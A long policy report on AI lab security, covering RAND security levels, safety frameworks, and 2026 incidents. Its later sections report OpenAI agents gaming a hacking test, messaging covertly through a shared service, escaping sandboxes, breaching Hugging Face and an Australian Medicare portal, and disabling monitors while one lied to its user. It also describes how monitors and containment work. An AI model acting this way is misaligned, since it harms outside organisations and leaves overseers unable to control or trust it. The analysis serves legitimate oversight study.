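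An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they did not lead to his departure. She disputed his description of OpenAI's security, and said the company had dealt with the incident and told its board about it before he joined.

Accounts conflict about why Aschenbrenner lost his job, and no public document settles the question. Neither side disputes that he, an alignment researcher, had warned OpenAI's leaders about theft before Katrina Mulligan, Paul Nakasone or Aristedes Mahairas arrived. That weakens the idea that researchers didn't recognize the threat of espionage until former officials explained it. It also weakens the critics' view that outsiders brought in the concern with security, although Aschenbrenner later argued that the United States must keep its lead over China.

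Aschenbrenner lacked the authority of a director, who can put a subject on the board's agenda, or of a corporate security chief, who can order changes. But a board seat doesn't guarantee security. Will Hurd, a former CIA officer, was one of OpenAI's directors when the hacker got in.

### RAND's five security levels

Nevo and colleagues grade a lab's defenses by the strongest attacker those defenses are likely to stop. They rank attackers from amateurs to the most capable governments and give a rough size for each kind of operation.

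| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
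| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

At level 5, a lab would have to hold off an attacker with a thousand times as much money as at level 3. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a proposed set of requirements for level 5, concentrates on measures that a lab must plan years ahead, such as constructing secure buildings and buying suitable hardware.

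On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below level 3 (summarized in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, said that was "well below what you need" against a state like China.

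Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, but Anthropic's own August risk report gives a similar picture. The company said its protections were meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers who combine previously unknown software flaws, and said no frontier developer could stop them. OpenAI was less specific, telling the Financial Times that it takes protecting its technology seriously "as a matter of national importance".

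### How much credit the veterans deserve

Two and a half years after Nakasone joined OpenAI's board, neither lab could reliably stop the attackers that former intelligence officials know best. The hires may still have helped, but without a comparable rating from 2023, nobody outside the labs can tell whether they have climbed two levels since then or none. Attackers have also improved, partly by using AI, so labs must strengthen their defenses just to stay at the same level.

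There is a strong case for crediting engineers without government careers with whatever progress there was. According to RAND's 2026 report, the measures needed at the lower security levels are close to ordinary industry good practice, which most frontier developers may already follow. A competent commercial security team can put them in place. Government experience should matter most at levels 4 and 5, which neither lab has reached.

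Anthropic's defenses fit this reading. Its August report lists ten controls, including hardware security keys, a rule that two people must approve access to weights, and a limit on how fast data can leave its servers. The speed limit works because weights are large. If a model filled two terabytes and the limit were one megabyte per second, copying it out would take about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic announced the two-person rule and early limits on outgoing data in May 2025, three months before it set up its advisory council of former officials, so the council did not introduce them.

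Companies also did not need the veterans at OpenAI and Anthropic in order to make weight protection a formal commitment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found this commitment in 11 companies' safety policies and thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine.

The case for hiring veterans is stronger when the attacker is an employee. FBI and CIA officers have exposed false job applicants, recognized when a foreign service was recruiting a colleague, and searched rooms for microphones, which few software engineers have done. The labs are now hiring many people for this work. Ma reports that Anthropic hired 9 people for counterintelligence in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November, and that OpenAI hired 9 in 2025 and 22 in 2026. These figures count people by the work they do, not by their earlier careers, so some may never have served in government.

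Government experience does not guarantee good security. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* reports that suspected Chinese hackers got into classified systems at both agencies. Companies also have to listen to the experts they hire. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, hired 16 people for counterintelligence in 2026. That same year, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his job after admitting to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. China denies any espionage, and Nvidia's board does not think company secrets were compromised. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that by the time a security professional raises the alarm, an executive may be too emotionally invested to listen.

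Security work at the labs may be as short of money as of skill. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the labs' spending on cybersecurity does not match what they say about the risks, and that they should be "required to do a lot more". Neuberger and Rosen made their criticisms from outside the labs, which suggests that a lab can get expert advice without hiring a former official, though acting on the advice is harder.

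A veteran inside the company might still help with information that outsiders cannot share freely. Rosen argued that labs would benefit from the government's classified threat assessments, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). Former officials often know whom to ask for these assessments and may hold the clearances needed to read them, but the government has to be willing to share them. In *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026), military investigators describe helping companies guard against foreign spies, while some executives complain that the help is often one-sided.

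#### Measuring the improvement

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check the veterans' results. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of its ten controls and did not identify the six. It had good reason to, since a list of weak points would help a thief, but readers can't judge how well the controls work without the caveats. Success is also hard to see, because if a careful interviewer turns away a spy, the company may never learn that the applicant was one.

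The known failures provide only partial evidence. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the key gave access to Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. Supporters of hiring national security veterans could cite the fast response and the safe weights, while critics could object that Anthropic learned what its contractors were doing only because an outsider told it.

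A lab could provide more evidence on this by hiring outside teams to try to steal its weights every year. It could publish each team's budget and whether the team succeeded, while keeping the methods secret. These results would fit RAND's scale and show whether defenses were improving, but not who had improved them.

### Misalignment in a well-guarded model

In the summer of 2026, Claude models took unauthorized actions against real computer systems during hacking tests, without any theft of model weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A lab that protects its weights at level 5 could still have a model with both alignment problems.

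Some defenses against weight theft also help contain a misaligned model. A limit on outgoing data, for example, slows both a spy and a model that is trying to copy itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among its measures for blocking harm from the company's own models. This overlap makes the veterans' work more valuable to alignment than preventing theft alone would suggest, but researchers still have to find out why a model misbehaves and train it to behave differently.

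The argument from theft applies to research as well as hiring. If alignment work matters only while a lab controls its models, a lab that cannot keep out a hostile state has a reason to stop improving its algorithms until it can protect both its weights and its insights. Each advance makes the weights and insights more valuable to steal, and Anthropic expects AI capabilities to improve faster than its defenses mature, so a pause would give the security team time to catch up.

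The main objection to a pause is that rivals would keep going, perhaps with worse security and less interest in alignment. A pause that had to last until a lab had built level 5 facilities could also be very long, and the lab would need revenue in the meantime to pay for them. These problems are serious for a lab acting alone, but less serious if the leading labs paused together.

Better security would slow development somewhat even without a formal pause. Rosen said the labs would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and restrict what employees can access, all of which could delay new models. A veteran who pressed for these measures would be slowing the AI race, although critics accuse veterans of speeding it up. The same restrictions could keep some alignment researchers from the models they need to study.

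## Cyber and biological misuse compared with misalignment in safety rules

A lab's safety framework, unlike its protection of model weights, helps determine what the lab itself may do with a model. If security veterans were crowding out alignment work, outsiders might see that the framework had strict rules about hacking and weapons but vague ones about misalignment. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules are firmer on misuse than on misalignment, but OpenAI's already were before most of its veterans arrived, and Anthropic's rules on misalignment have become more explicit since it hired its own.

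### What the rules require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised on 15 April 2025, concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model at High makes an existing danger significantly worse, while a model at Critical could create an unprecedented danger.

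Anthropic revises its rules more often. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It has four thresholds.

| Lab | Threshold | What the lab requires or plans |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, High: the model helps a novice make a known weapon | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release |
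| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, High: the model automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Self-improvement, High: the model is worth a good mid-career research engineer to every OpenAI researcher | Security controls |
| OpenAI | Critical in any of the three areas | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
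| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Classifiers, vetting of trusted users, attempts to break the safeguards, and security controls |
| Anthropic | The model replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | The same protections over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers |
| Anthropic | Misaligned systems could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Published reports on the models' abilities and tendencies, Anthropic's monitoring and the level of risk |
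| Anthropic | The model automates AI research or dramatically speeds it up | Records of all critical development work, alignment assessments, ambitious security research and outside review |

OpenAI's safety rules are stricter about misuse than about misalignment. OpenAI cannot release a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon unless it has strong safeguards. But a model doesn't cross any threshold just by deceiving its testers. OpenAI puts deception, hiding abilities during tests and unauthorized self-copying on a separate list of "research categories", which it promises to study. Some of these categories add requirements, but mostly for models that have already reached High or Critical in one of the three main areas.

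Under OpenAI's rule on self-improvement, a model at the High level would be speeding up the research that produces its successors. OpenAI would have to protect the model from theft but would not automatically need evidence that it was aligned. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the revision, pointed out that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment. However, OpenAI lists a report on such safeguards as a possible response when a model in any category can also carry out long plans without direction.

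Where the misalignment rule applies, OpenAI can satisfy it by showing, for example, that the model can't act on its own, that it avoids harm even in unfamiliar situations, that it reliably follows instructions, that monitors would catch it misbehaving, or that it lacks the access to do damage. The commentary called these directions inadequate and objected that OpenAI had not specified how sure it must be.

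Anthropic sets a separate threshold for misalignment. A model reaches it when it has enough access, independence and capacity for subterfuge to make sabotage plausible, whether or not anyone has seen it try. For models that reach this threshold, Anthropic mainly plans to report on the problem, whereas for weapons it lists specific protections. Anthropic also recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models will not commit such sabotage. It expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it.

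Anthropic has no cyber threshold at all, which is surprising for a company that has withheld models because of their hacking ability.

### Changes since the veterans arrived

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, shortly before Katrina Mulligan joined. It tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, "model autonomy", and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, so misuse was already the main subject. According to the same commentary, the old version had "one extremely frustrating sentence on alignment".

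The 2025 revision came ten months after Paul Nakasone joined the board, and its effects on alignment were mixed. OpenAI added safeguards against a misaligned model operating inside the company. It also split up model autonomy, keeping thresholds for self-improvement but moving autonomous copying and long-range autonomy to the research list. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (versions given extra training for a particular purpose). "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote, according to Fortune (2025), though he was happy overall to see the update.

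Two of the former officials' concerns lost priority in the framework, which would be odd if the officials had rewritten it around those concerns. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to the research list, explaining that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It removed persuasion from the framework and now handles foreign influence operations through its other policies. Senator Mark Warner had counted election security among Nakasone's strengths.

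Anthropic's rules don't fit the theory any better. The company's advisory council includes two former heads of the American nuclear weapons agency and a former NSA cybersecurity director, Dave Luber. Anthropic's earlier thresholds included nuclear and radiological weapons, but the current ones name only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic still has no threshold for hacking. In May 2025, before the council existed, the company narrowed its security standard so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

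Misalignment has meanwhile become more prominent in Anthropic's policy. Under the previous version, the company had to make a written case about misalignment only once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research (Anthropic, 2026). In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but admitted that ruling out this level of ability was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which requires regular risk reports.

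Version 3.0 also weakened Anthropic's promises. The company had previously committed to keeping the risks from its models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and commits unilaterally only to the plans. It reasoned that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* judged it better to be honest about such constraints than to retain promises that a company won't honor.

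The change loosened the rules on weapons as well as those on misalignment. The employee who led the rewrite had been pushing for it for about a year, since before Richard Fontaine joined Anthropic's trust and before the advisory council existed. Critics of the veterans could still see what they fear in that argument about rivals.

Fontaine, a trustee, is the veteran with the clearest formal role in Anthropic's policy. The board must consult the trust before approving changes to the policy, and since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report. The trust must also approve the reviewers. A trustee who used these powers well could do a lot for alignment work, but neither Anthropic nor the trust has published what Fontaine advised.

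### Why misuse is easier to regulate

A simpler explanation for the difference is that labs know how to test for misuse. OpenAI sets thresholds for a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Measurability is the hardest of these five criteria for misalignment to meet.

OpenAI tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon by asking it questions that specialists wrote about each stage, from the initial idea to releasing the agent. The specialists know the right answers because people have already done related laboratory work. Cyber tests give even clearer results, since an attack either breaks into the target or fails.

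Labs can test safeguards against misuse in a similar way. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program, which pays people who break the classifiers. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reported meeting the goal in October, almost three months early. It had compared an automated attacker's results with those from bounties it ran on its biological classifiers from April to September.

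Alignment tests exist too, but their results are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes giving models very hard hacking tasks with a tempting shortcut, attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attacked those systems in 56% of tests, while its successor, Astra, never did.

Finding no misbehavior is a good result, but how much it proves depends on the number of tests. If a model behaves well in all 300 tests, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as about 1%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of tests. Over a million similar tasks, that rate would mean about 10,000 attempts at misbehavior. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

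A misaligned model that recognizes a test could behave well until the test is over, unlike a faulty aircraft part, which performs no better when an inspector is present. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August risk report, which devotes more than 60 pages to misalignment. The report's argument, which no single test score could replace, rests on eight claims, with conclusions such as "somewhat unlikely".

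According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model built for long tasks took unwanted actions during limited internal use in July 2026, and the company's tests had not covered them. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, and restored limited access with closer monitoring. It later cancelled another model's release because of alignment tests. Misalignment can therefore stop a model without a formal threshold, but OpenAI learned what to test for in July only after employees encountered the problems.

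The rules differ because misalignment is harder to measure than cyber and biological misuse, but that doesn't make the difference wise. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that defending only against dangers one can describe in detail is "doomed", especially when the danger is a model acting on its own. The harder a model's behavior is to test, the more a lab may need a rule that requires caution without a test result. Labs also choose which tests to develop. If veterans persuaded a lab to spend its testing budget on weapons risks, misalignment would stay difficult to measure, and the lab could then use that difficulty to justify weaker rules. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

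One remedy is to require developers to make a safety argument instead of reporting a score. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI is working on a framework for this but calls full safety cases an aspiration for now.

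Legislation has also pushed OpenAI to treat loss of control as its own category in its safety rules. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California law and the European Union's code of practice. It has risk tiers for loss of control alongside those for cyberattacks and weapons.

### Models and discoveries the labs held back

Concern about misuse has led labs to restrict access to models even where their rules did not require it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected technology companies, through Project Glasswing, so they could test its hacking abilities. It later restricted access to Mythos 5 in a similar way.

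The line between misuse and misalignment has since become less clear in Anthropic's safeguards. Some business customers did not want Anthropic to keep their data, but without records it is hard to spot a thief using a customer's account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a compromise that keeps the records in cloud storage the customer controls. The company cited both misuse and "autonomous misbehavior" as reasons for stronger safeguards.

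#### Astra

OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had a cyber rule to apply. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also set up monitors to check Astra's reasoning for signs of misalignment whenever the model worked as an agent.

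By 1 September, OpenAI was sure of Astra's ability to exploit software flaws. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert assessment, it took over a computer by having the browser open a single file.

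OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It didn't refuse the other 8.5%, which helps explain why OpenAI also relied on classifiers and restricted access.

OpenAI's rule called for halting development at Critical until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training but let other work continue under tighter controls. A strict reader could call that a breach. OpenAI could reply that in early August it had only failed to rule out Critical, and that it had safeguards in place by the time it confirmed the rating. It had also expected in 2025 to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still promising a revision on 18 August 2026 in *Pacing model development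 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay may be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. But OpenAI also gave a second reason, its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Its safeguards for Astra cover both criminals who use the model and a misaligned model acting on its own.

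The Astra case is good evidence against a simple trade-off between security and alignment. A model that can break into well-defended systems is dangerous whether a criminal directs it or it acts on its own, so a cyber threshold can force a lab to do alignment work. If veterans helped write or enforce OpenAI's cyber rule, they helped alignment too. But OpenAI has not disclosed whether they did, and it was already tracking cyber risks before it hired them.

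OpenAI also had a commercial reason to manage access carefully. According to Fortune (2026), the company regards sales of AI for cyber defense as a critical source of revenue. Giving trusted defenders the strongest version first protects the public and attracts customers.

#### The cryptography disclosure

In the third case, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 that each company, during tests of models it had not released, had discovered flaws in some of the codes that keep internet communications secure. The flaws lie in the mathematics behind the codes, so they had always been there. The companies judged that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

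The labs had already told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December, the NSA called for a faster move to the new standards, citing private disclosures from AI companies. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that eight technology companies backed the call, but that the week's mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the threat was. The joint statement was partly meant to calm people.

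Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop similar attacks. Both plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than intended.

### What security experience may have added

Former officials were most likely to be useful in the cryptography disclosure. From their years at the NSA, Nakasone and Luber would know which officials to tell first about a broken code, how to tell them securely, and how much a public warning might give away. That knowledge could have saved days at a time when a leak could do harm.

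Even so, the labs might well have made the same disclosure without them. Security researchers, many of whom have never worked in government, normally tell the people responsible for a system before they tell the public. OpenAI, for example, was privately telling the software's maintainers about the two browser flaws that Astra had found. Neither lab has revealed who first contacted the government about the cryptography, or whether Nakasone or Luber took part.

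There is a little more evidence about restricted models. Nextgov reported that former Pentagon official Sasha Baker, speaking at a conference in spring 2026, argued that cyber defenders should get a chance to understand OpenAI's next model, then called Spud, and perhaps use it to patch flaws as it became widely available. OpenAI used much the same approach with Astra a few months later. But Baker was responding to Anthropic's announcement about Mythos, and she cited an existing OpenAI program for trusted users. Her remarks show that a veteran publicly supported the policy, but not that she designed it.

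The labs have also sought narrower expertise. Digital Watch's *AI safety push sees Anthropic and OpenAI recruit explosives specialists* describes an Anthropic opening for someone to design and monitor its safeguards on chemical weapons and explosives, and to respond to warning signs in real time. The team behind OpenAI's framework was hiring researchers and a threat modeler, who works out how a disaster might unfold. Coulton (2025) reported that OpenAI also planned a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders and other security practitioners.

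A chemist who knows which step keeps most amateurs from making nerve agent can write a better test than a retired general or a machine-learning researcher. Such specialists would make the misuse rules more precise whether or not they had worked for a government. Hiring them would crowd out alignment work only if the lab would otherwise have spent the money on alignment, which we can't tell from job advertisements. OpenAI's new threat modeler might also help with alignment, since the job covers catastrophic risks in general.

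### Britain's AI Security Institute

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. The announcement emphasized chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and excluded bias and freedom of speech. Critics fear that security veterans will bring a similar change to the labs, so the institute's later work is a useful comparison.

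The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned that the institute would now confine itself to harms with a clear perpetrator. It compared this to worrying about who is flying an airplane while ignoring whether the airplane is safe. Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, worried instead that security could become a reason for superficial checks that approved AI for military use before it was ready.

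Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, promised that it would still take seriously the problem of controlling "AGI-like systems", meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most tasks. Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* described the new name as mainly an attempt to please the Trump administration, but predicted that dropping bias as a topic would leave more attention for catastrophic risks.

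Hogarth kept his word on alignment, at least at first. When the AI Security Institute published *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* under its new name, it was hiring for one team to counter misuse and two to counter loss of control. One of those two works on control, which means designing safeguards that hold even if a model tries to defeat them. Its researchers have a stand-in for a misaligned model attack the safeguards, and they measure how often it succeeds. The other team works on alignment, because the institute doubts that control methods will keep working once models become too capable for people to check.

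The alignment team asked questions that many researchers at the labs would recognize, such as how people can reward good behavior on tasks they can't judge themselves, and how they can tell whether small errors left over from training will add up to something dangerous. The institute also set up a fund offering academics and nonprofits up to £200,000 each for research on safety and security. A grant of that size might pay for a small project, but not for experiments on the largest models.

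The institute's plans and job openings show that alignment remained part of its work after its name changed, so the prediction that it would deal only with people who misuse AI was wrong. They don't show how much money alignment received compared with misuse, so work on misuse may still have crowded out some alignment work. The institute also has no products to sell, whereas a lab that adopts the language of security may be trying to win government customers.

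## Security breaches caused by the labs' own models

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into other organizations' computers without anyone having told them to. This was both a security breach for the victims and a case of model misalignment at OpenAI, so it doesn't fit the usual separation of misuse from misalignment, which makes sense only if a person is behind every break-in.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

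In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Their agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a program can reach, and many had no permission to use the internet or communicate with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 12 May, two months before the attack, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file in a shared service that supplied software to the sandboxes. Agents gradually came to use the service as a message board. Two weeks later, an agent got onto the internet.

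An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who later needed the information did not understand what it meant. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents crashed the service. OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials, closed a route the agents had used to gain extra privileges, and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. The service was running again by 8 July, when agents regained internet access and started a new board.

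OpenAI had also resumed its hacking tests. In one of them, ExploitGym, agents must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and combined them with previously unknown flaws to run commands on dozens of the company's servers and take some private data. From 13 July, agents also attacked OpenAI's own network and eventually gained full control of a research cluster.

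OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The next day, staff linked the alarm to the intrusion that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI admitted its involvement.

Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the software it distributes or copied a whole database. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such findings cover only the logs and machines the company examined.

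#### Why the agents did it

OpenAI blamed four kinds of misaligned behavior: the agents cheated to get a better score (reward hacking), kept going when a task looked impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. OpenAI also found that an earlier training run had reinforced attempts to probe the surrounding systems, and that these attempts had become more common during the run.

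The test itself contributed. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An employee can tell a manager that an assignment is impossible, but OpenAI's agents rarely gave up.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spend six days on site examining what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority used the board. But of the 533 active there as the attack accelerated, more than 90% quickly joined in.

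The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorized it. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. Some agents refused to take part, and a few destroyed files to stop others from transferring private data.

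Wijk and colleagues found that the agents hacked another company for days to learn how an automated scorer worked. The state attorneys general thought the agents were after an answer key, but many could already work out the hidden codes. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes, and they wanted to make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, and the hacking did not improve their scores.

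OpenAI called the incident a warning shot, and one of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major one that "might be the last one we get". The incident is strong evidence that a misaligned model can cause the kind of security breach that labs used to expect from criminals and spies.

### The Medicare portal and the disabled monitors

On 19 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI reviewed the incident and found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

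Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, it emailed the public tip-off address of the agency responsible for Medicare. The agency's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. According to Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, officials were furious with OpenAI about the delay, although the government had clearly been slow too.

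ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents interfered with systems meant to monitor them. On 3 October, an agent making a repair switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It based this on an earlier instruction not to send messages while it searched a chat history. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed a monitor while moving a program to a new system. That agent then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

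Both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards before weakening them. OpenAI thinks this behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents were too determined to finish their tasks, but it admits that it has no "satisfying explanation". Even benign over-persistence is a problem for anyone relying on monitoring, because an agent can disable the monitoring without trying to escape.

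Other labs besides OpenAI have had this problem. Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured its internet access, according to Office of Representative Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that in May 2026 METR used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to document 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

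### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced changes in August 2026 and described more that autumn. Some confine a model, some monitor it, and some try to change how it behaves.

| | August 2026 | October and November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Stronger sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access, and a two-week pause in some training | Training without an internet connection, and a way to stop research models' output within 35 seconds |
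| Monitoring | Monitors on all tool-using training and tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Monitors on all internal uses that involve tools, and on most other uses |
| Alignment research | Training to stop safely, to be honest, and to distrust unauthorized instructions | Alignment testing as part of internal deployment |

#### Containment

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting that work resume. It designed the new controls so that a single break-in would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

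In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments and tests in which the company's strongest models attacked them. The findings included escapes from virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. It is reassuring that OpenAI looked for these weaknesses, but its new defenses still had to be tested against them.

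On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on its news page *Safety*. Nine days later it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers safeguards from training to release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), work also stops automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet.

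#### Monitoring

OpenAI has given the most detail about monitoring. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (roughly a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't tell within another 30 minutes whether the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

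An agent could therefore misbehave for up to an hour before anyone stopped it, whereas the agents in July had days. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. In July, OpenAI already monitored many training runs, but not the hacking tests.

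Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that it needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. As with other monitoring, this could count toward either security or alignment.

#### Alignment research

OpenAI's account of its alignment research is less specific. The company is rewarding models for recognizing broken tasks, asking for clarification and stopping safely. It is also building exercises that train models to distrust unauthorized instructions and keep to their original permissions, even after they find a password or encounter a persuasive agent. These exercises directly address the causes of the July attack. OpenAI did not disclose in its August announcements how many people or how much computing power it had assigned to this work, or how far the new training had reduced each kind of unwanted behavior.

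The best public sign of progress is that Astra, unlike GPT-5.6 Sol, never attacked the surrounding security systems in OpenAI's later tests.

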